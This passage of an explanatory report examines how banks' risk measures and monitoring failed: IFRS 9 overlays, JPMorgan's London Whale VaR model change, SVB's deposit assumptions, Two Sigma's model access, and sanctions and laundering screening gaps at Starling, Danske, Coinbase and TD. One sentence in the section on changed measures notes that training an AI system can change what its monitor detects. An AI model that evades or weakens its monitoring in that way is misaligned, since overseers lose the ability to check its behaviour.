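| Dental practice defaults | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| Total defaults | 200 | 300 | 300 |
| Total loss | £0.8 million | £1.2 million | £1.2 million |

If the bank back-tests its final provision, it finds no error. If it tests the model alone, it finds that the model predicted a third too few defaults. It has to test each group separately to see that the model does not distinguish restaurants from dentists when energy is expensive.

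The bank in this example looks only at the final provision, so nobody repairs the model. The next year, it doubles its restaurant lending and keeps the overlay. Default rates stay the same, and 550 borrowers default. The bank has provided for only 450 defaults, so its provision is £400,000 short.

The PRA has asked for the missing test several times. In *Thematic feedback from the 2022/2023 round of written auditor reporting*, Saporta (2023) encouraged banks to back-test more models in more detail, both before and after adjustments. Bailey repeated the point in 2024 and, in *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 expected credit losses (ECL)* (2025), asked for similar monitoring.

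### What supervisors found when they examined overlays

The most detailed public evidence comes from the ECB's *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024). In November 2022 the ECB asked 51 banks, almost half of those it supervises directly, how they provided for risks with little history, such as energy shortages, climate change and war. It repeated the exercise a year later.

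Overlays made up roughly a quarter of the provisions on loans that were not in default, so they raised the models' own figures by about a third. The share showed no sign of falling as the pandemic receded. In the UK, the Bank of England found that adjustments had increased modelled losses by around 21% on average in June 2021. The audit firm Forvis Mazars, in *Financial reporting of European banks* (2026), put overlays at 9% of loan-loss allowances in 2025, down from 10% in 2024. Its total appears to include loans already in default, which carry large provisions, so the 9% is not directly comparable with the ECB's figure of roughly a quarter.

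Many banks could not justify their overlays well. The ECB found that a third lacked a sound process for handling information and relied too heavily on subjective judgement. A common flaw was the umbrella overlay, which covers many risks without distinguishing between them, like the 50% added to restaurants and dentists alike. Saporta described similar shortcuts in the UK, such as downgrading every customer in an industry by one notch.

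The ECB also compared each bank's provisions at the end of 2023 with its profits before provisions. Banks with higher profits had made larger provisions through overlays, but their model-based provisions showed no such link. A bank can use overlays to smooth its results by putting extra money aside in a good year and releasing it in a bad one. The correlation doesn't prove that banks did so, because some of the more profitable banks may have lent to riskier customers whose problems the models missed, and a comparison at a single date can't rule that out. But the ECB had already found signs of profit smoothing in provisions in 2020, and the new figures suggest that it happens through the part that staff set by hand.

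Banks can also add an overlay for a risk without updating other decisions that depend on it. A bank that adds a lump sum because restaurants have become riskier should also consider whether its restaurant loans belong in Stage 2. Only 49% of the ECB's banks let their adjustments influence staging even partly, up from 43% a year earlier. The banks that did not had lower provisions relative to their loans. The ECB suggests that such gaps last because a bank that learns more about its borrowers' risks usually has to set aside more, which gives it an incentive not to look too closely.

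About 65% of the banks had a process for deciding on overlays and for identifying new risks often enough. But 44% described no clear division of tasks, including who should escalate a problem. These banks also gave finance and business staff little or no part in the work, which left the risk department to propose overlays with few people checking them.

The ECB's review sets no expiry date for an overlay. In the PRA's letters, an overlay typically ends when the bank repairs the model or when the expected losses occur. Saporta saw banks remove adjustments after a new model had fixed the fault, and Bailey reported in 2025 that adjustments for borrowers under pressure from inflation had generally shrunk, for example where the shock to incomes had already taken effect. Ending overlays this way is more sensible than setting a fixed date if banks rebuild their models promptly, but they often don't.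 In 2023 some banks were still using old models that they rated as underperforming, and Bailey described redevelopment plans that run for several years, so a temporary overlay can easily last that long.

Both supervisors described better methods. The ECB praised banks that recalculated individual borrowers' default risk after adding higher interest costs to the borrowers' accounts, or that simulated a further fall in the value of property securing the loans. It wants banks to adjust the chance of default or the loss rate for the affected borrowers, so that the change also affects staging. It also warned against relying on economy-wide figures. A trade war might bankrupt exporters without reducing national output, and a model that uses only total output would miss those bankruptcies.

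The PRA's most useful idea is probably the operating boundary, the range of economic conditions in which a bank expects a model to work. If a bank built its model on years when inflation stayed between 0% and 4%, a forecast of 9% puts the model outside its boundary. Staff can then consider an overlay before any borrower defaults. Some banks check current conditions and their forecasts against these boundaries, and test how their models respond to values outside them. In 2025 Bailey found that other banks had no such process and no plans for one.

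### Overriding the model for a single loan

Loan officers make the same kind of correction when they approve an applicant whom the score would reject. Examiners mostly see these decisions in confidential reviews, so there is little public data on them. In their 2011 guidance, the Federal Reserve and the OCC told banks to find out why staff overrode a model and to track how those cases turned out. They considered a high rate of overrides a likely sign that the model needed work. The same was true of overrides that consistently improved the results, since staff who keep outperforming a model probably know something the model leaves out.

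For example, a lender with a cut-off score of 640 might receive 10,000 applications. Of the 4,000 applicants who score below 640, officers approve 200, an override rate of 5%. They also reject 300 of the 6,000 who score above it, also 5%. If the rate of approvals below the cut-off jumps to 15% in a month, either the applicants have changed or the officers have stopped trusting the score. The lender can see this jump long before it can count defaults. It can also compare override rates across branches and officers, because an officer whose bonus depends on the number of loans has a reason to approve applicants below the cut-off.

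A reason code is a short standard label that the officer must choose for each override. If 90 of the 200 approvals carry the label "new job, higher pay", the score is probably using old income data, and the lender can fix that for everyone. The lender would learn almost nothing if those 90 were labelled "manager's discretion" instead.

The lender then has to wait for the outcomes. Suppose the model predicted that 12% of those 200 borrowers, or 24, would default, and only ten (5%) do. The officers may have picked out the safer applicants, or the model may have overstated the risk for everyone below the cut-off. To find out which, the lender could approve a small random sample of applicants below the cut-off. If about 5% of them default too, the model overstated the risk and the officers added nothing, whereas a rate of 12% would show that the officers can pick out safer applicants. Some of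 the sampled loans will lose money, which is one reason to keep the sample small.

The 300 high scorers whom officers rejected have no loans to repay, so the lender can judge those rejections only if it also approves some of these applicants at random.

### When judgement beats a broken model

The case for correcting models by hand is strong when past data are no guide to what will happen. The ECB calls overlays the best solution for risks that banks lack the data to model. In its view, forcing such a risk into a statistical model makes the model worse, and ignoring the risk is worse still. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS6/23* (2023), a policy statement on model risk, also accepts adjustments as an important tool. In the restaurant example, staff were right to distrust the model, and without their overlay the bank would have been £400,000 short in the first year.

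The overlay corrected the total, but that doesn't show staff had good judgement, because it didn't improve anyone's understanding of which borrowers were in danger. The model alone predicted 150 too few restaurant defaults and 50 too many dental ones. With the overlay, it predicted 100 too few restaurant defaults and 100 too many dental ones, so the errors still added up to 200. If staff had instead raised the restaurant figure to 250 and left the dentists alone, the total would have been 50 too high, but they would have found the real problem. A bank that scores overlays only on the total would still prefer the cruder overlay that staff used.

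One year's results are also weak evidence of how well staff correct a model. If a bank added a large overlay in 2020 and then saw few defaults, it may have misjudged its borrowers, or it may have judged them correctly and government support prevented the defaults. To separate skill from luck, the bank needs to compare many overlays, across several portfolios and years, with a simple baseline. One option is a rule that raises each group's prediction by the percentage the model missed last year. If staff overlays are no more accurate than that rule, the bank could use the rule instead and save staff time.

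To compare the model's estimates and the staff's corrections with actual losses, a bank needs to record, before the outcome is known, the model's original figure, the size of the adjustment, the reason for it and the losses staff expected in each group. If the bank keeps only the adjusted provision, it can't tell how wrong the model was or whether the corrections helped.

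## What happened when the people being measured could change the measure?

A bank that adds an overlay can keep the model's original figure on file. When staff change the model itself, a new figure replaces the old one, and a manager who sees only the new figure can't tell whether the risk has fallen or the calculation has changed. This is most dangerous when the same staff's risk limit depends on the figure.

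The best-documented case is the "London Whale", a loss of at least $6.2 billion on trades by a London team at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. The bank's own task force published its findings in January 2013, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) in March. The Senate's investigators collected nearly 90,000 documents and reviewed more than 200 recorded calls and message exchanges, so they could often compare staff's later accounts with records from the time. Several of the London staff declined interviews, so their side of the story comes mostly from those records.

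### A breach that ended without a sale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office managed about $350 billion of deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London team also ran a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts in which one side pays a regular premium and the other pays out if a company defaults on its debt. The portfolio's notional, the amount of debt its contracts referred to, grew from about $4 billion to $51 billion during 2011 and reached $157 billion by the end of March 2012.

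In late 2011 the bank told the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines how much capital a bank needs. The obvious way was to close positions, but that was expensive. *A whale in shallow waters* (Valérian, 2017) explains that a few banks dominated the market and JPMorgan was the largest of them, so it would have struggled to find anyone to take the other side at a good price. The traders estimated that closing 35% of the portfolio could cost $516 million.

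Changing a model cost almost nothing. On 22 December Javier Martin-Artajo, who oversaw the trading, emailed a plan to cut risk-weighted assets by $13 billion. He expected $7 billion of the cut to come from model changes and only $2 billion from reducing the portfolio.

The traders then bought more derivatives, which pushed up the office's VaR. The office had a VaR limit of $95 million at the 95% level, and the whole bank had a limit of $125 million. On 16 January 2012 the office breached both, and the breach of the bank-wide limit lasted four days. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, and the bank's chief risk officer raised the bank's limit to $140 million on 23 January, until the end of the month. According to the email asking for their approval, a new model would soon cut the office's VaR by 44%.

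The actual cut was larger. For 27 January, the first day on which the bank used the new model, the office's VaR was $132 million under the old model and $66 million under the new one. This ended the breach, although the Senate subcommittee could find no significant action to reduce the VaR other than the change of model.

JPMorgan left the office's limit at $95 million. Because the new model roughly halved the measured VaR, the traders could now hold positions that the old model would have measured at about $190 million, and they used much of the extra capacity. By 6 April the new model put the office's VaR at $68 million, within the limit, while the old one would have put it at $192 million.

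The change misled investors as well. The bank reported that the office's VaR averaged $67 million in the first quarter, only $3 million more than in the previous quarter, although the portfolio had tripled. By then the trades were so large that other traders had noticed them and newspapers had reported on them. On 10 May the bank announced that it had returned to the old model, and it revised the first-quarter figure to $129 million.

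### Who proposed, reviewed and approved the model

Martin-Artajo asked for the new model and gave the job to Patrick Hagan, a mathematician in the office who worked with the traders and had never designed a VaR model. Hagan built it in October and November 2011 and told the investigators he had felt rushed. JPMorgan said it was somewhat unusual for a business unit's own employee to design the unit's risk model, but that the bank's policy allowed it.

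The Model Review Group, part of the bank's central risk division, was responsible for approval, so JPMorgan formally had an independent check. On 23 January Martin-Artajo told Hagan to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation". The bank's task force later found some evidence that this pressure had made the reviewers hurry and may have made them more willing to overlook flaws.

The reviewers found mathematical and practical problems and asked for plans to fix them, but nobody set dates and the office never carried the plans out. JPMorgan normally ran a new model alongside the old one for several months. This time the reviewers did only a limited back-test, because the office lacked the data for a fuller one. The task force found that the reviewers had not compared the two models' results. On 27 January staff agreed by email to start using the model if the January tests looked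 all right, even if the review was unfinished. A member of the central model-risk group approved the model three days later.

Hagan said he had been told to design VaR models that would reduce the office's risk-weighted assets. Yet in the paper describing his method, he called it conservative and expected it to produce higher VaR figures than the old model. It usually produced figures about 20% lower, and he couldn't say exactly why, because he had never fully understood the old model. He was "very surprised" when the investigators told him that the new model had halved the office's VaR on its first day.

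JPMorgan denied changing the model to give the traders more room. It said it wanted more accurate results and early compliance with new Basel rules. Both may have been real reasons for starting the project in 2011, but they don't explain the hurry in January. In emails, staff presented the new model as the way to end the breach, and Dimon told Congress that it had allowed the traders to take more risk. The OCC, the bank's main supervisor, had received notice of the change and the expected fall in VaR but asked no questions.

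### Dividing by the sum

Hagan also ran the model every day. He had no money for an automatic data feed, so he entered figures into several spreadsheets by hand, which often took hours. The reviewers had called this process "error prone", and a formula error did later come to light. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) treats that error as an example of a very common problem.

The model had to work out how far certain default rates implied by market prices had moved. Hagan intended the spreadsheet to subtract the old rate from the new one and divide the difference by the average of the two. It divided by their sum instead. Suppose a rate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%:

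Intended: (2.2 − 2.0) / 2.1 = 9.5%

Actual: (2.2 − 2.0) / 4.2 = 4.8%

The sum of two numbers is twice their average, so the error halved every movement. It would have been hard to spot on a chart, because the results still rose and fell on the right days, only at the wrong scale. Calculating the result for a single pair of rates by hand would have exposed it.

The task force concluded that the error had probably halved the volatility in the calculation and lowered the VaR. The error affected only one part of the model, so it does not by itself explain the fall from $132 million to $66 million. The office had also estimated correlations incorrectly and added a component that the reviewers had never approved. In April a separate problem with market data lowered the portfolio's reported VaR by about another $10 million for five business days.

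### A warning of $6.3 billion

Another measure, the comprehensive risk measure, still showed the risk growing. It estimates, at a 99% confidence level, how much a portfolio could lose over a year in very bad markets. JPMorgan's central model team put this figure at $2.0 billion on 4 January 2012 and $3.2 billion on 18 January. Technical problems then stopped the calculations for five weeks. The next result, for positions held on 22 February, was $6.3 billion.

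On 2 March the office's chief market risk officer forwarded the results to Martin-Artajo and said they looked like "garbage", by which he later explained he had meant unreliable. The head of the central team replied within days that the model had not changed. The office had added $33 billion of positions since January, which he thought fully explained the latest increase of about $3 billion.

The eventual loss was very close to the measure's figure of $6.3 billion, but partly by coincidence, because the measure covered only some kinds of position and the traders bought many more in March. The better warning was that the figure had tripled in seven weeks while the model stayed the same. According to the Senate subcommittee, the office received this warning early enough to avoid the very large trades of late March.

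Hagan first challenged the measure's mathematics. When the central team defended it, he found a way to lower the result without changing the formula. Banks could apply the comprehensive measure to some credit trades and a different one to others, depending largely on the type of trade. On 21 March Hagan proposed sorting the positions in whatever way produced the smallest capital requirement. Colleagues warned him by phone not to put such ideas in emails, then helped him pursue the proposal. At the end of March the bank let him choose the most favourable split, on condition that each trade then stayed in its category.

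The bank's definition of a loss could also hide a breach. Senior managers were supposed to give the portfolio extra attention if it lost more than $70 million in one day or over five days. But when staff added up the five days, they left out any day with a loss above $70 million, to avoid penalising the same loss twice. If the portfolio lost $15 million, $80 million, $20 million, $10 million and $15 million, the true total would be $140 million, but staff would count $60 million and report no five-day breach. Even with such methods, the office breached its limits and advisories more than 330 times between January and April.

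### The deposits at Silicon Valley Bank

California's banking regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank on 10 March 2023, and the Federal Reserve published a review of the failure that April. The bank had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. It limited how far a rise in rates could reduce its economic value (the value of what it owned minus what it owed), but it had breached that limit on and off since 2017. In April 2022, with rates rising, the bank changed its model to assume that customers would leave their deposits in place for longer, which ended the breach without removing any risk.

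The assumption matters because a deposit that pays little interest is a cheap loan from the customer. When market rates rise, that loan becomes more valuable to the bank, and the gain is larger the longer the customer is expected to leave the money. In the model, this gain offsets part of the loss on the bonds.

For example, a bank might have $100 billion of bonds, $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of shareholders' money. Interest rates rise by two percentage points, and the bonds lose $8 billion. If the bank assumes that deposits stay for one year on average, the model calculates a gain on them of about 2% of $90 billion, or $1.8 billion. The shareholders' money falls by $6.2 billion, or 62%. If the bank assumes three years, the gain is about $5.4 billion and the fall is 26%. A bank with a limit of 30% could therefore go from a serious breach to none by changing only this assumption.

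The Federal Reserve's reviewers found little support for Silicon Valley Bank's new assumption. Much of the deposits' value had arrived recently, so the bank had little history to go on, and depositors usually move their money sooner when rates rise. The bank also removed hedges against higher rates. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion.

### Open access at Two Sigma

Two Sigma is an investment adviser, not a bank, and uses models to decide what to buy and sell for its clients. In a January 2025 order, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that Two Sigma staff had recognised by March 2019 that the protection of some models was weak. Employees who built models could change parameters, the numerical settings that affect how a model behaves, in a database that live models used. The firm did not fix the problem until August 2023.

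In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models, which led Two Sigma to make trades for clients that it would not otherwise have made. The firm repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost out, and agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the findings. Even a reviewer who had competently approved each of these models might not have known what the firm was running a month later.

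### How a changed measure creates room

At JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank, the risk figure fell while the risk stayed the same or grew. The effect on a limit is easy to calculate. If measured risk is the size of the positions multiplied by some factor in the model, then:

largest permitted position = limit / factor

If the factor halves, the largest permitted position doubles, even though nobody has voted to raise the limit. On 23 January, JPMorgan raised the whole bank's limit by 12% until a set date. The new model let the traders hold positions about twice as large, with no expiry date.

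People can distort a measure of their own risk without lying. A trader who believes his positions are safe will see a high risk figure as a mistake and look for the cause, but he has no such reason to examine a figure that is too low. Even if every fault he finds is real, correcting only those faults will push the figure down. A measure can also be distorted without any intention, for example when training an AI system changes what its monitor can detect.

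The table compares the calculations of JPMorgan's investment office with the bank's standard ones or, for VaR, with the earlier model. The differences are all in the same direction.

| Measure, 2012 | Standard or earlier model | Office's model |
|---|---|---|
| VaR, 27 January | $132 million | $66 million |
| Risk-weighted assets, mid-January | $40.3 billion | $20.9 billion |
| Loss if credit spreads widened by 10%, late March | $245 million | $145 million |

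A credit spread is the premium for insuring a company's debt. Three differences in the same direction could be chance, especially since they all concern the same portfolio. The emails about ending the breach and lowering capital are stronger evidence that staff wanted low figures. But a supervisor who can't read a bank's emails can still make a table like this.

### Was the old model too conservative?

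The office argued in its defence that the old VaR model overstated the risk, and Hagan had evidence for this. At the 95% level, losses should exceed VaR on about 12 or 13 days a year. Hagan said the bank had no such days in the previous year. If the days are independent, the chance of that result under a sound model is 0.95^250, or about three in a million. Losses tend to cluster, so the true chance is higher, but the old model probably did overstate the risk of the positions the bank held in 2011.

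Hagan's count doesn't show how overcautious the old model was, or that it would remain so for a portfolio three times the size. The count also seems to have covered the whole bank, not this portfolio alone. On 10 April 2012, the next trading day after 6 April, the portfolio lost $415 million, six times the new model's VaR and more than twice the old model's $192 million. One day can't refute a VaR model, and this one came straight after the press reports, but the loss makes it hard to argue that the old model was too conservative by then.

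The office made a similar case against another limit, which restricted how much it could lose if all credit spreads rose by a hundredth of a percentage point. Its risk managers objected that spreads on weak companies usually move further than spreads on strong ones, so adding up the effects of equal moves gave a misleading total. The criticism was fair, but JPMorgan's investment bank already used a version that corrected the flaw, and the office could have adopted it in January. Instead, the office stayed in breach until May, when more detailed limits replaced the old one. According to the Senate subcommittee, the portfolio would have breached those too.

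### Telling an improvement from an escape

Banks need to be able to replace bad models, so a ban on changes that lower measured risk would do harm. The most informative safeguard is to run the new model in parallel while the old one still sets the limits. If daily results follow a bell curve and the new model produces half the correct 95% VaR, losses will exceed the model's figure on about 21% of days. Over 60 trading days, or about three months, that means about 12 exceptions, compared with three for a sound model. A fault as large as the one at JPMorgan would therefore show up quickly.

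A three-month test is less useful for showing that the old model overstates risk. If the model has no exceptions in that time, the traders' case gets stronger, but a sound model would also have none in about one in 22 such periods. The test also depends on honestly reported daily losses. The Senate subcommittee found that the investment office had hidden more than $660 million of losses for several months by overstating the value of its derivatives. A back-test using those values could have made a bad model look sound, so people outside the unit should supply the prices.

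Silicon Valley Bank would have learned less from parallel running, because mass withdrawals are rare and three quiet months provide little evidence about them. A bank in that position can instead show its board the results under the old and new assumptions, with the evidence for each. In the example above, directors would have seen falls of 62% and 26% side by side and could have asked why the bank should expect customers to stay two years longer.

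A bank can also forbid changes to a measure during a breach. If the old model is wrong, this rule may force traders to sell good positions at a loss. At JPMorgan, those losses could have reached hundreds of millions of dollars. But the bank can avoid a forced sale by temporarily raising the limit, as JPMorgan did on 23 January. Raising the limit may still be a bad decision, but everyone can see how far the risk exceeds the original limit, who allowed it and when the permission ends.

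When a bank adopts a new model, it also has to reconsider the limit. At JPMorgan the new model halved the VaR, so a limit of $47.5 million would have been as strict as the old $95 million, and the office, with a VaR of $66 million, would still have been in breach. Staff had recommended lowering the limit to $70 million, which would have ended the breach but left the traders almost no room to add risk. The board might reasonably prefer a looser limit if it believes the old model exaggerated the danger, but the traders shouldn't get one automatically.

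Approval from outside the unit is essential, but it was not enough at JPMorgan. The reviewers let the office use the model before it had fixed the problems they found, and nobody checked afterwards whether the fixes were made. The reviewers also could not count on much help from the office's own risk staff. According to the magazine CFO, the task force found that some of these staff did not feel independent enough to challenge the office's practices, and that its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up their positions. Outside reviewers need the power to keep the old model in place until the new one is fixed. Someone other than the designer should then run the new model.

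Two Sigma needed a simpler control. It could have let employees propose changes to live settings but not make them, and had software compare the running version with the approved one every night. Someone could then have seen any unauthorised change within a day.

The Senate subcommittee recommended that banks disclose any new model that materially lowers measured risk or required capital, and that supervisors investigate it. Some of these investigations would find nothing wrong. Banks also change models often. JPMorgan had used at least four for this portfolio since January 2012, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss*, and it described the effect of the latest change as insignificant. It would take less work to require banks to publish the old and new models' results together for the first year. Investors reading JPMorgan's first-quarter results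 in April 2012 would then have seen an average VaR of $129 million next to the $67 million the bank reported.

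## How did monitoring systems miss most of what they were meant to watch?

A monitoring system raises no alerts about activity it never examines, so its coverage can fall sharply with much less effort than JPMorgan's traders needed to lower a risk figure that managers saw every day. Between 2022 and 2025, regulators fined four banks and a crypto firm that had each left part of their business outside the software they installed to catch sanctioned customers, money launderers or market manipulators. In the worst case, the software did not cover 92% of all transactions.

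### Starling Bank and the 39 names

Starling is an app-based British bank with no branches. It grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023. British banks may not deal with people on the Consolidated List, the government's register of sanctions targets, so every 14 days Starling's software compared its customers' details with the list.

In September 2024 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), a British regulator, fined Starling Bank £29 million. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the failure in the bank's sanctions screening to a wrong setting that dated from 20 July 2017. The software compared individual customers only with people on the sanctions list who had UK citizenship or residency, which was 39 names out of 3,088, or 1.3%. A sanctioned person who had recently moved to London, but whom the list still placed abroad, could have opened an account without raising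 an alert.

Starling's compliance staff began their first full review of sanctions screening in January 2023. On 30 January they discovered that the system had not raised any sanctions alerts on individual customers since 1 July 2022. Nobody had spotted this earlier because the bank kept no figures on alert volumes. It also had no record of anyone testing the software at installation or later.

Starling corrected the setting on 10 February and spent the next two weeks rescreening its 3.5 million active customers, which produced about 48,000 alerts. Most presumably concerned people who only shared a name with someone on the list, but Starling found that at least one sanctioned person had opened an account.

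The FCA had already described the narrow screening in a letter to Starling in March 2021, 22 months before the bank's staff found the fault. It pointed out that Starling's policy promised screening against British, European, UN and American lists, but the bank checked only for people known to live in the UK or have links to it. Starling had accepted the risk of missing others, with little explanation. The FCA told it to bring the policy into line with its practice and to consider screening more widely. Neither side seems to have counted the names. A count of 39 out of 3,088 would probably have been harder for a British bank to defend than a description like "people with links to the UK".

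Starling also did not screen all its international payments, and it screened the rest with a tool built for checking customers. When it rescreened almost four million payments going back to 2017, it got 795,712 alerts, or about one for every five payments. The review lasted until September 2024 and found some possible sanctions breaches.

### Wrong settings at Danske and Coinbase

Filters at the Irish branch of Danske Bank, Denmark's largest bank, excluded some customers from monitoring, much as a setting at Starling had discarded most of the names on the list. Danske created the filters in 2005 for its group-wide monitoring system, which it extended to Ireland a year later. The filters excluded categories such as banks, insurers and stockbrokers, including some customers whom Danske itself rated as high-risk. When a new Irish money-laundering law took effect in 2010, Danske did not check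 whether the filters complied with it.

The Central Bank of Ireland's *Enforcement Action* (2022) estimates that Danske's Irish branch failed to monitor 348,321 transactions between August 2015 and March 2019. These were 2.43% of the branch's transactions, so a report on overall coverage would have shown nearly 98%, even though none of the excluded customers' transactions were monitored. Danske's internal auditors had identified the problem in May 2015, but nobody told the Irish branch, which found out in October 2018.

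Irish law also requires Coinbase Europe, the Irish subsidiary of an American crypto exchange, to monitor its customers' transactions, although it is not a bank. Its system had 21 rules. Five of them checked the blockchain address in each transaction, which identifies where someone holds crypto assets, against lists of addresses that the firm linked to crimes such as ransomware. Three errors prevented some addresses from matching. Cryptonewz (2025) quotes an example from Coinbase, in which the rules overlooked addresses separated by special characters. A program that looks for one exact address can easily miss it in a record that joins two addresses with a semicolon.

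According to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Settlement Notice* (2025), these rules did not fully check 30,442,437 transactions between April 2021 and April 2022. They were worth about €176 billion and made up 31% of the firm's transactions. After rescreening them, the firm had to review 184,790 of them and sent the authorities 2,708 reports of suspicious activity, some more than three years after the transaction. The Central Bank fined the firm €21.5 million.

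Three errors in Coinbase's monitoring system dated back to October 2020. One lasted ten months before anyone noticed, and the other two lasted more than 17. Coinbase stresses that it fixed the errors within two to three weeks of detecting them, according to a statement reported in Insurance Journal's *Irish Regulator Fines Coinbase Europe 21.5 Million Euros Over Monitoring Failures* (2025), and the dates in the settlement notice support this. Coinbase's American company, which ran the system, repaired the first error in September 2021 without finding the others. An outside firm's review found them the following April. An error in one rule is a good reason to test every rule that handles the same data, and doing so here could have revealed the other two errors seven months earlier.

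### Missing data at JPMorgan

Banks also monitor their own trades and those of clients who use the bank's access to an exchange. The software looks for signs of manipulation such as spoofing, in which a trader misleads others about supply or demand by placing orders he intends to cancel. It needs a record of every order, including those that never led to a trade.

In June 2021, while connecting a new exchange, JPMorgan's staff discovered that much of this record was missing. The gaps affected at least 30 exchanges and other trading venues, and some went back to 2014 or earlier. The worst gap was at one American exchange. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, found that the bank had failed to monitor more than 99% of order messages there from 2014 to 2021, several billion in total. Most of these messages came from three firms that traded by algorithm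 through JPMorgan.

The bank had not configured some of its data feeds to deliver complete records. Each quarter it compared the data in its surveillance systems with the data that should have been there. But according to the CFTC's *In the Matter of J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* (2024), staff left out the feeds that came directly from exchanges, because they regarded an exchange as a "golden source" that needed no testing. An exchange's own record is the best evidence of what traders sent it, but the bank's copy can still be incomplete, so the two should be compared.

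In September 2020, nine months before the discovery, JPMorgan settled charges of spoofing between 2008 and 2016. In the settlement, it told the CFTC that its systems now monitored trades on more than 40 futures and options exchanges. The bank says it did not know about the gaps at the time. The number of exchanges was a poor measure of coverage, because an exchange with 1% of its messages in the system counts the same as one with all of them.

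The OCC and the Federal Reserve also fined the bank in March 2024, by a combined total of nearly $350 million according to Banking Dive. Two months later, the CFTC fined it $200 million, half of which the bank could offset against the other fines. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Released From OCC Order Over Trading Surveillance Gaps* (2026) reports that the OCC ended its order in March 2026 without giving a reason.

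### Scope that never grew at TD Bank

TD Bank, the American arm of a Canadian bank and the tenth-largest bank in the United States, installed its transaction-monitoring system in 2008 with some ready-made rules from the vendor. From about 2011 the system did not cover domestic ACH payments (the electronic transfers Americans use for wages and bills), most cheques, or transfers between TD accounts. Its scope hardly changed over the next decade, even though the way people made payments changed a great deal.

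TD pleaded guilty to criminal charges in October 2024. In the Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, it admitted that between January 2018 and April 2024 it had not monitored 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion. These made up 92% of its transactions by number and 74% by value. Several staff members had known about the gaps for years and had proposed ways to close them.

TD's handling of Zelle, a service for sending money from a phone, shows how a monitoring system can formally cover a product but barely monitor it. The bank began offering Zelle in April 2017. In 2020 it added Zelle payments to two rules designed for wire transfers. These rules raised an alert when a personal customer received about $10,000 or sent about $9,000 within five days. But TD limited personal customers to $10,000 of Zelle payments in any 30 days, so a customer had to use nearly all of that allowance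 within five days to trigger an alert.

Ordinary payments were far below that level. The *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, reports about 300 million Zelle transactions at TD between 2017 and 2023, worth over $75 billion. The average payment was therefore about $250, and someone would have had to send 36 of that size in five days to reach $9,000. TD expected these rules to produce fewer than ten alerts a month, yet in July 2021 its executives told the OCC that the bank had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle.

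In about 2011, TD switched off several rules for detecting large cash transactions by businesses. The bank intended to recalibrate them and switch them back on, but they stayed off until late 2022. Meanwhile, two money-laundering networks moved hundreds of millions of dollars in transactions that these rules might have caught.

Errors in the bank's own reports hid part of the problem. A 2017 assessment correctly recorded that TD was not monitoring domestic ACH payments. Later assessments listed ACH as covered, although the system examined only international ACH payments, a small fraction of the total. The mistake went uncorrected because nobody had traced which types of payment each rule checked.

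The gap became obvious when TD compared its old system with a replacement in the summer of 2023. Over a test period of five and a half months, the new system covered roughly $1 trillion more in wire transfers. A senior manager replied, "WOW, there is a significant difference". The comparison, in effect a test against a challenger model, exposed the gap because the new system selected its data differently.

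TD had a strong financial reason not to monitor more types of payment, because each one would produce alerts that it had to pay people to read. The bank expected its departments to keep their costs flat from year to year, and it estimated that the new system's alerts would require almost three times as many anti-money-laundering staff. The Department of Justice found that TD added no new rules from at least 2014 until late 2022. FinCEN, however, counted a dozen new rules between 2013 and 2015, mostly for foreign transactions. Both agencies found that TD largely neglected domestic payments.

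### Why silence looks like safety

Customers complain quickly when a filter stops too many payments, but nobody complains when it lets through a payment it should have stopped. Fewer alerts also mean less work for investigators and lower costs, so a manager may well be pleased to see the number fall.

Suppose a large bank's sanctions filter raises no alerts for a week. Either none of the bank's new customers resembles anyone on the list, or the filter is broken. Starling's rescreening shows how unlikely the innocent explanation is. It produced about 1.4 alerts for every 100 customers. If each alert concerned a different customer, and customers are independent of one another, the chance that 1,000 new customers would produce no alerts is:

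(1 − 0.0137)^1,000 = about one in a million

Starling gained more than 11,000 customers a week on average between 2017 and 2023. A working filter should therefore have raised roughly 150 alerts a week on new customers alone, but Starling went seven months without one. Nearly all of those alerts would have been false alarms. Regular false alarms are still good evidence that a filter is comparing names, though investigators tend to regard them as waste.

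A partial failure is much harder to notice. At Coinbase Europe, 16 of the 21 rules were working normally, and a surge in business had produced more alerts than staff could review. In 2023 the firm sent Ireland's financial intelligence unit more reports of suspicious transactions than anyone else did. Anyone judging the system by its output would have worried that the firm had too few investigators rather than too few alerts. The firm told the Central Bank of Ireland about its backlog when it applied for registration in 2022, but it didn't know about the faulty rules because its American sister company had not told it.

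### How much got through

A large monitoring gap does not necessarily mean great harm. Danske reported that an outside firm later reviewed transactions and found a very low risk that those it examined were suspicious. According to Banking Dive, a JPMorgan spokesperson said the bank's review of the missed data had found no employee misconduct and no harm to clients or the market. Both banks had an interest in these findings, but they are plausible because most trades and payments are innocent. Coinbase Europe filed about one report for every 11,000 transactions it had missed. The transactions it reported were worth just over €13 million, less than 0.01% of the €176 billion total.

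TD is the clearest case of serious harm. Three criminal networks moved more than $670 million through its accounts. The switched-off cash rules made this easier, but better monitoring coverage would not have stopped all of it, because one network bribed branch staff with gift cards and another had help from five employees.

Banks can also reasonably argue that they shouldn't watch everything equally closely. American law requires monitoring in proportion to risk, and a monthly salary from the same employer is unlikely to be laundered money. If TD had applied its wire transfer rules to every wage payment, its investigators would probably have spent much of their time on harmless alerts.

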